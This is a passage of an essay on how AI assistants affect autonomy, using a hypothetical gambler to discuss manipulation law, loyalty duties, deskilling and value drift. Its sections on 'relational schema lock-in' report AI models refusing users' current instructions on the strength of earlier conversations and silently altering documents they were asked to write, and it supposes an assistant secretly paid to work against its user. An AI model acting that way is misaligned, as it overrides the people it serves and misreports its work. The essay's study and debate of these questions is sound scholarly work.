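The ban partly addresses the problem of the second agent because it covers effects as well as aims. According to the Act's recitals, a company need not have intended the harm, so a developer whose assistant had learned to exploit family quarrels couldn't defend himself merely by saying he meant no harm. But he might dispute whether a technique that nobody chose is "purposefully" manipulative. A good answer, suggested by Pepp and colleagues' condition, is that the assistant uses the technique because of its effect.

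The ban covers access, another of the conditions, only when a system uses it to influence someone in a forbidden way. Reading the gambler's bank account falls under data protection law. The ban also doesn't mention her plans; the test is whether she suffers significant harm. She has a strong case if the assistant leads her to lose her rent money, but a reader led to choose a sponsored novel has almost none, however little he understood about how he came to choose it. An assistant that secretly made the gambler stop betting might also escape the ban, because it did her good.

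The ban involves consent indirectly, by protecting people's ability to make informed decisions, which they need in order to consent to anything. Under the recitals, the ban also shouldn't affect lawful psychological treatment that meets medical standards, such as explicit consent. That leaves room for a therapy chatbot that, at a patient's request, changes what she wants, but not for a betting firm that relies on a line in its terms of use for consent.

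Proposals for a duty of loyalty deal with opposed plans more directly. Jack Balkin suggested in 2016 that companies holding sensitive data about people should be "information fiduciaries", with duties like those of doctors and lawyers. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog proposed in 2021 that companies shouldn't use people's data or design products in ways that conflict with the best interests of those who trust them. The developer of the gambler's assistant would break this duty by taking the firm's money to work against her, even if everything the assistant told her was true and she never placed a bet.

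The duty arises because people expose themselves to a company they trust, so it would also limit what the company could do with that access. It would add protection beyond consent, because a company couldn't excuse a serious betrayal by pointing to terms its users had clicked through. It wouldn't stop a second agent from influencing people, nor should it, since a loyal therapist also influences people.

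In 2019, Lina Khan and David Pozen objected to Balkin's proposal because a company such as Facebook already owes duties to its shareholders, who profit when it holds users' attention and sells advertisements. They argued that it couldn't loyally serve both shareholders and users. This is a serious problem if the new duty is only a promise to treat users well. But the law can put customers first where their interests conflict with the owners', as it does when it stops a private hospital from selling patients operations they don't need. Such a rule would probably make some business models illegal, and a betting firm's secret payments to an assistant should be among the first things banned.

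Deciding what loyalty requires is harder. If it means serving the gambler's best interests, an assistant might block the £2 bet in the office sweepstake, even though she had decided it was harmless. The assistant would then resemble the secret helper who hated gambling. If it instead had a duty to follow her considered instructions, and she could change the ones she had made for bad evenings only slowly, she would remain in charge of what counts as help.

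Someone must also be able to detect disloyalty. If the gambler is like most of the readers in the bookshop experiment, she can't. Salvi and colleagues suggest independent audits of a system's instructions and behaviour, and even a requirement to keep recommendations separate from commercial aims. Auditors could ask two copies of the assistant the same questions, tell only one that its user was trying to give up betting, and compare how often each recommended the bar.

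In *The ethics of extension*, Stronge (2026) goes further and favours public or cooperative ownership of such systems. He argues that the devices people use to remember and decide are in effect parts of their minds, so companies with interests of their own shouldn't control them. He also cites Seth Lazar's idea of AI agents that run on people's own devices and answer only to them. The gambler could see the appeal without accepting the whole theory, because an assistant on her own phone that sent nothing to its developer and earned nothing from her bets would give the betting firm much less to buy. But if she controlled it completely, she could also tell it on a bad evening to find her the best odds, so she might still want her sister to hold the password.

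## Losing autonomy to a machine that does not manipulate

Suppose the gambler gets the assistant that runs on her own phone and earns nothing from her bets. It has no hidden aim, and its advice is usually good. In January she asks it only what to do on Friday evenings. By spring she also asks what to say to her sister when they quarrel about money, and by autumn she asks whether her sister is treating her fairly and how much she should mind. She is happy with nearly every answer. In December her phone breaks, and she spends a miserable weekend unable to decide whether to have lunch with her father.

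Nobody has opposed her plans, and she consented at every step. Taylor would say she has lost no autonomy, since he thinks only another agent's direction can take it away. But she seems to run less of her life than she did in January. She may have lost the skill of making such decisions through lack of practice, or the ability to tell good advice from bad. Her values may have formed around the assistant's suggestions. Or the assistant may be holding her to something she told it months ago. Each explanation could be true on its own, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

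### Skills that fade

Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, argue that AI advice can reduce its users' autonomy. Like most accounts, theirs divides autonomy into competence and authenticity, but they look at both within a single domain, such as diagnosing patients or managing money. A person can lose autonomy in one domain and keep it everywhere else, and the loss may not matter. A programmer who can no longer write code alone, but writes better programs with an assistant, may have made a good exchange. They think losing control over one's decisions and values is much worse.

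The evidence that skills fade comes from several professions and from students. Financial professionals reported that as they relied more on AI, they knew less about their customers and about how to do the work unaided. Auditors who had mostly worked with audit software were worse at audit tasks than colleagues with similar experience. Doctors who had relied on diagnostic systems became less confident in their own diagnoses. Students who reviewed each other's work gave specific, relevant comments with the help of an AI tool, but shorter and vaguer ones after researchers took it away.

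This evidence is weaker than it looks. The financial professionals were judging themselves, and the auditors may already have differed from their colleagues. A doctor who learns how often a machine finds what she missed perhaps ought to be less confident. The students' comments suggest that they had learned little from the tool, not that they had lost a skill. Buijsman and colleagues also acknowledge that the study didn't cover long-term effects.

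A 2025 Polish study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues comes closer to measuring a loss. It compared colonoscopies that experienced doctors performed without AI, before and after their clinics introduced an AI system for spotting polyps. The doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of patients before and 22.4 percent after. The study was not randomized, so changes in workload or in the patients could explain part of the drop.

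None of these studies measured a person's ability to run her own life. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) suggests that losing a skill matters if a person needed it to see her situation accurately, to judge it by her own values, or to act on that judgement. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is no less in charge of her life. Working out what she thinks about a quarrel with her sister is a skill that matters in this way, but remembering which bars have betting machines is not.

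### Advice that is hard to judge

A person can also lose competence without forgetting anything. Buijsman and colleagues point out that the failures of most tools are obvious. A broken shovel looks and feels broken. Radiologists learn to notice when a patient in an MRI scanner stops holding their breath, and pause the scan because the image will be inaccurate. Failures of AI systems usually have no such signs. An image recogniser that relies too much on colour may label another bright yellow object a banana and report high confidence.

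Without warnings, people can't easily tell when to follow a system and when to question it. Experiments support this part of the argument fairly well, since people often follow wrong advice from AI and reject correct advice. Explanations of how a system reached its answer should help, but Buijsman and colleagues report that the popular methods of explanation haven't led people to better decisions.

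The gambler can judge some of the assistant's advice by its results. She will know if the quiz night it suggested was dull. But if it told her to apologise to her sister and the quarrel ended, she can't tell whether the quarrel would have ended anyway, or whether she owed an apology. To judge that advice she needs her own view of the quarrel, and she has stopped forming one.

Suppose the assistant gives bad advice 10 percent of the time, and at first she catches half of it, so 5 percent of her decisions go wrong. A year later she catches none, but the assistant has improved and gives bad advice only 5 percent of the time. Her decisions are as good as before, even though she no longer corrects the assistant, so she can lose competence without her results getting worse.

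### Values that form around suggestions

Losing authenticity is harder to detect than losing a skill. Buijsman and colleagues accept that people's values change as their lives do, but propose that a change is authentic only if the person could in principle become aware of it, since otherwise she can't judge whether it fits her central commitments. They argue that AI advice can change what people value without their noticing, and that many small changes may accumulate.

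In one experiment they cite, by Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute, people classified medical images with help from a biased AI. They made errors that matched its bias, and kept making more errors than other participants after the AI was removed. In another, led by Maurice Jakesch, a biased writing assistant shifted people's opinions about social media, much as the autocomplete suggestions did in Williams-Ceci and colleagues' study. Only 10 percent noticed the bias when it agreed with their existing views, and 30 percent when it didn't.

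These experiments show that an AI system can influence people after they stop using it. But misreading an image is a mistake, not a change of values, and the researchers tested people only once, soon afterwards. Such influences could plausibly build up into different values over the years, but Buijsman and colleagues only "postulate" that they do.

Their condition for authenticity also needs work. The gambler probably picked up her horror of debt from her grandmother without noticing, but could become aware of this if somebody pointed it out. She could likewise notice what she has picked up from the assistant by rereading her messages. Almost any change passes if awareness only has to be possible, but much of an ordinary upbringing fails if it has to be likely. It is more useful to ask, as Christman does, whether she would have resisted the change if she had paid attention to it. Suppose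 the assistant has talked all year about setting boundaries, where her family would have talked about loyalty, and she now thinks of her sister mainly as someone to keep at a distance. If she reread the messages and was appalled, that would be good evidence that the new attitude wasn't her own.

Buijsman and colleagues say we can often see such changes as a kind of manipulation, but that seems wrong for an honest assistant. Nobody wanted the gambler to care less about loyalty. The assistant talked about boundaries, but not because doing so would change her. It therefore hasn't manipulated her by the condition Pepp and colleagues proposed. She could still have lost some of her authenticity, just as an illness can take away self-control without anyone intending it.

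### Designs that keep people in practice

Buijsman and colleagues recommend redesigning how people and AI systems work together, instead of changing only the software. They make five main proposals.

1. **Warnings.** A system should tell its user when a case is unlike those it learned from, or when it may be missing a relevant fact. NarxCare, an American system that predicts whether patients are addicted to opioids, looks at their purchases of medicines, which can include painkillers for a pet. It could flag prescriptions from vets.
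2. **Separate tasks.** People are bad at watching for the rare mistakes of a machine that does their job for them. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, one radiologist and an AI system examined the scans independently, and a finding by either could lead to further tests. Screening became more sensitive and took less work, and the radiologist stayed in practice.
3. **Regular practice without AI.** Pilots already train to keep up skills that automation would otherwise let them forget.
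4. **Positive friction.** An interface can include small obstacles that make users stop and think about what they want.
5. **Adaptation.** A system can adjust to a user's values, so that she is under less pressure to adjust to its values. This matters most to people outside the Western cultures whose values dominate current systems.

The gambler could apply some of these proposals herself. She could write her own reply to her sister before looking at the assistant's, and go without the assistant one week a month. Writing first would keep her in practice and give her something to compare with its advice. But the proposals are largely untested. Buijsman and colleagues say evidence on the warnings is still lacking, and they know of no results on whether training designed for AI would help.

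The last proposal also carries a risk, because an assistant that adapts to the gambler's values needs a record of them, and that record may become outdated if she changes her mind.

### When old instructions become defaults

In January the gambler told the assistant that her father's company makes her want to bet, and asked it to keep her replies to him cool. In December she decides to make peace and asks it to accept his invitation to lunch. It drafts a message saying that she would love to come once things have settled down. She is tired and the message sounds like her, so she sends it.

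Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, calls this "relational schema lock-in". An assistant builds a picture of a user from earlier exchanges and lets it override her current instruction without her permission. In the gambler's case, the assistant is following a plan she has dropped, and nobody has a rival plan for her.

Yang collected 118 public reports of behaviour related to this problem. In one, a user asked for one more image after announcing several "final" attempts, and the assistant refused, calling the requests procrastination. Such reports show that people encounter the problem but not how often. Another refusal delighted the user, a programmer who had told an assistant not to supply complete code, in order to learn how the project worked, and later asked for some anyway. The assistant was following an instruction meant for that moment, as the gambler's sister does when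 she keeps the bank card on the 20th.

Yang then tested six AI models. Each talked for ten rounds with a simulated executive about his removal of an employee called Alex. The executive then asked for a letter or announcement that went against the conversation so far. GPT-5.5 supplied it in all 45 runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in only 4, and the other four models in 26 to 44. When Yang made the same requests without the earlier conversation, the five models still available complied all 130 times. Of the documents the models did supply, 36 percent contained changes nobody had requested, such as an added apology. In a second scenario, a founder decided after a long discussion to keep a company private. Only 9 of 90 responses announced that decision as asked, while 36 presented it as a delay.

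Some of this reluctance is reasonable. The executive gave no reason for his reversal, and a good human secretary might also check before sending a letter that contradicted everything he had just said. Changing the letter without telling him is harder to defend.

Yang gave 360 adults an imaginary investment to see how people respond. They used an assistant to help write a letter supporting it, later decided to withdraw, and asked the assistant for a cancellation letter. The assistant's replies followed one of six scripts.

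| Assistant's reply | Sent the cancellation | Sent a suspension instead | Sent nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the cancellation | 88.3% | 0% | 11.7% |
| Questions the decision, citing the user's earlier reasons | 46.8% | 0% | 53.2% |
| Questions the decision without citing them | 55.0% | 0% | 45.0% |
| Asks whether the user wants its opinion | 60.7% | 0% | 39.3% |
| Openly opposes acting at once | 59.6% | 0% | 40.4% |
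| Writes a letter that only suspends the investment | 11.7% | 75.0% | 13.3% |

People who received the altered letter were no more likely to feel that the assistant was trying to change their minds than people whose assistant had complied. Of the 45 who sent it, 11 said afterwards that they still wanted to cancel. The other 34 said they now preferred to suspend, but so did 43 percent of those with the compliant assistant, so people changed their minds easily when no real money was at stake. Because Yang wrote the altered letter, the experiment can't show how often real assistants produce one. It does suggest that many users would miss it, and that openly questioning users has a drawback too, since even asking permission to comment stopped many from acting.

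### Evidence from real conversations

Sharma and colleagues studied ordinary use on a much larger scale. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. They looked for three kinds of "disempowerment potential":

- **Reality distortion:** the conversation could give the user false beliefs, for instance by confirming that the government is following her.
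- **Value judgement distortion:** the user hands over moral judgements, such as whether she is a good person.
- **Action distortion:** the user hands over decisions or actions that express her values, such as what to write to a partner.

To protect users' privacy, AI models rated and summarised the conversations. Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076 percent of them, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential of the other two kinds was rarer, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5 percent of those about health, and under 1 percent of those about software.

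These figures measure opportunities for harm, and the second and third categories largely measure delegation itself. A user who asked Claude to write all her difficult messages and never regretted it would still be counted. The researchers also looked for signs that something had gone wrong. In 0.048 percent of conversations, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them. In 0.018 percent, they had acted on Claude's advice or sent messages it wrote, and showed signs of regret, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". The researchers found no cases in which users' value judgements had actually become distorted. But they could detect such a case only if the user complained in the same conversation, and someone who hadn't noticed her values shifting would not complain about it.

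In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was lower when users expressed regret about their actions, but higher when they seemed to have adopted false beliefs. This is the problem of a treatment that changes the person judging it, so a company that trained its assistant only to please users might make the problem worse. The proportion of rated conversations with such potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't say why, though the people who leave ratings may have changed.

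Sharma and McCain listed Anthropic, which makes Claude, as their affiliation. The company benefits from low rates, and outsiders can't check the conversations. Claude models also did the rating. In the study's favour, the results aren't flattering, and the team published its instructions to the raters so that other companies could run the same test.

The accuracy of the ratings is also a problem. In a validation test, more than 95 percent of Claude's ratings came within one level of a human's. But there are only four levels, so "mild" and "moderate" count as agreeing, even though the reported rates for each subject include only conversations rated "moderate" or higher. Small errors matter because severe cases are rare. If 500 conversations in a million were severe, and the raters wrongly flagged 0.05 percent of the rest, about half of the flagged conversations would be mistakes.

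The study also looked at each conversation separately. The gambler's year would appear in it as several hundred conversations, most of them harmless.

### Mistaking a chatbot for a person

Some users in the study treated Claude as a therapist or a romantic partner. Marchegiani argues that people become less autonomous when they falsely believe a chatbot is human. An argument for this needs something like the following premises:

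1. A person governs a relationship less well if she is wrong about a fact that matters to why she is in it.
2. Some users falsely believe that the chatbot they are talking to is human.
3. Whether it is human matters to why they confide in it or follow its advice.

Taylor would reject the first premise unless somebody had deceived the user. But the user's mistake about whom she is confiding in could interfere with her aims, as the betting app's programming error interfered with the gambler's.

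The second premise is true of fewer people than the argument seems to need. Hardly anyone in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment made this mistake. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, suggest that this knowledge may not stop users from responding as though the chatbot had a human-like mind, because people are used to finding a mind behind fluent language. They may be right, but people can respond this way without believing that the chatbot has such a mind, just as they cry at films without thinking that anyone has died. To cover users who know the facts, the argument would have to show that their reactions guide their decisions despite what they know.

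The third premise also holds for some people and not others. Someone may confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and can't gossip. In one group of romantic conversations that Sharma and colleagues describe, more than half of the users insisted that the relationship was real, which is different from thinking that their partner was human.

The argument is stronger when applied to narrower mistakes. Suppose the gambler knows her assistant is software but believes that it worries when she doesn't write. She stays up to reassure it and turns down an evening with her sister. She would learn nothing new from a label saying "this is AI", but her false belief still makes her act against her own priorities.

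### What people want to hand over

Many people say they would like to delegate a good deal, even if the gambler's habits may seem extreme. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults who had used AI how much of certain everyday tasks they would want it to do. The survey covered 45 tasks in nine areas of life, and each person judged one task from each area. On a scale from 0 (none of the task) to 4 (all of it), the average was 2.40 for travel, 2.37 for communication and 1.51 for mental health. People chose "the entire amount" in 15 percent of their answers and "none" in 16 percent.

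People wanted to delegate more when they trusted the AI, had used it for that task before, or expected to save money. They wanted to delegate less when they feared that life would become less fulfilling. Privacy worries made no detectable difference once the researchers allowed for other factors. The link with previous use could mean that people keep using AI for what it does well, or that using it makes them want to hand over more. The survey can't distinguish these explanations because each person answered it only once.

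Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want "bounded autonomy", in which AI does much of the work and a person keeps some control. One participant wanted the AI to find an appointment but ask before confirming it. Yet only 8.8 percent of the written answers explicitly asked to keep the power to review, approve or override. The question was about how the AI should do the task, so others may have taken that power for granted. People who take it for granted may not notice when they stop using that power.

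Communication was among the areas people in the survey were most willing to delegate, but the regretted messages in Sharma and colleagues' study went to partners, former partners and relatives. The survey's category is broad, and rescheduling a delivery differs from ending a relationship. Still, people's willingness to delegate a task may not predict whether they will be glad they did.

### Many small consents

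An obvious objection is that informed adults may choose to depend on things. Most people follow medical advice they can't check, and many drivers can't find their way without a phone map. If the gambler was always bad at quarrels and would rather spend her evenings learning the trumpet, it is hard to see why she should have to practise quarrelling.

This objection is largely right about skills. Someone who relies on a map still chooses where to go, and she soon finds out if it takes her to the wrong town. A patient can get a second opinion, and her doctor answers to a professional body. These safeguards make up for the skill she lacks. They help less when an assistant also influences what she wants, because she would then be judging the arrangement by values the assistant had helped to form.

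Contrary to another assumption behind the objection, the gambler did not choose to depend on the assistant. She agreed to hundreds of smaller things, such as getting help with one message on a bad evening. If someone had asked her in January whether she wanted to be unable to decide about lunch without her phone by December, she would have said no. Suppose each decision she handed over took away half a percent of her remaining skill. She would not notice any single loss, but after 300 of them she would have less than a quarter of the skill left.

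The philosopher Warren Quinn described a similar puzzle in 1990. A man wears a device that can give him a constant electric current. Each week he is offered $10,000 to turn it up by one setting, which is too little for him to feel the difference, but he can never turn it down. Every step seems worth taking, yet he ends up in such pain that he would gladly return all the money. He consented to each increase, but that doesn't mean he consented to the pain. The gambler is better off than him in that she may be able to recover her skill, but worse off in that she may be losing the judgement she would need to notice what had happened. He can at least compare his pain with how he felt at the start.

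The changes can also reach beyond her mind. Sharma and colleagues argue that when people repeatedly act on distorted beliefs or on values that aren't theirs, their circumstances come to reflect those distortions. After a year of cool replies, the gambler's father might stop inviting her. She would then no longer get to decide whether to accept, and would have no obvious reason to wonder why the invitations had stopped.

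A monk who vows obedience gives up far more than she has given up, and Oshana would deny that his vow preserves his autonomy. But a single large consent can be better than many small ones in one respect, since the monk considered the whole arrangement before he entered it and could ask older monks what it had done to them.

Yet people rarely consent to the total result of anything important in their lives. Nobody who marries agrees to become the person she will be after twenty years of marriage, and careers and friendships also change people through thousands of minor choices. If autonomy required consent to the sum of these changes, almost no one would be autonomous. So although we can't defend the result for the gambler by saying that she agreed to every step, her lack of consent to that result doesn't prove that she has lost autonomy.

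How much autonomy she has lost depends on whether she can still stop relying on the assistant. She hasn't lost much if she can put it away and, after a few awkward weeks, make her own decisions again. But she has lost a good deal if she can't tell what she thinks of her father without asking it, even though it never misled her. She could find out by going without it for a fortnight every few months, then deciding with her sister whether to keep using it. The break should come before the decision, because otherwise she might ask the assistant what to decide.
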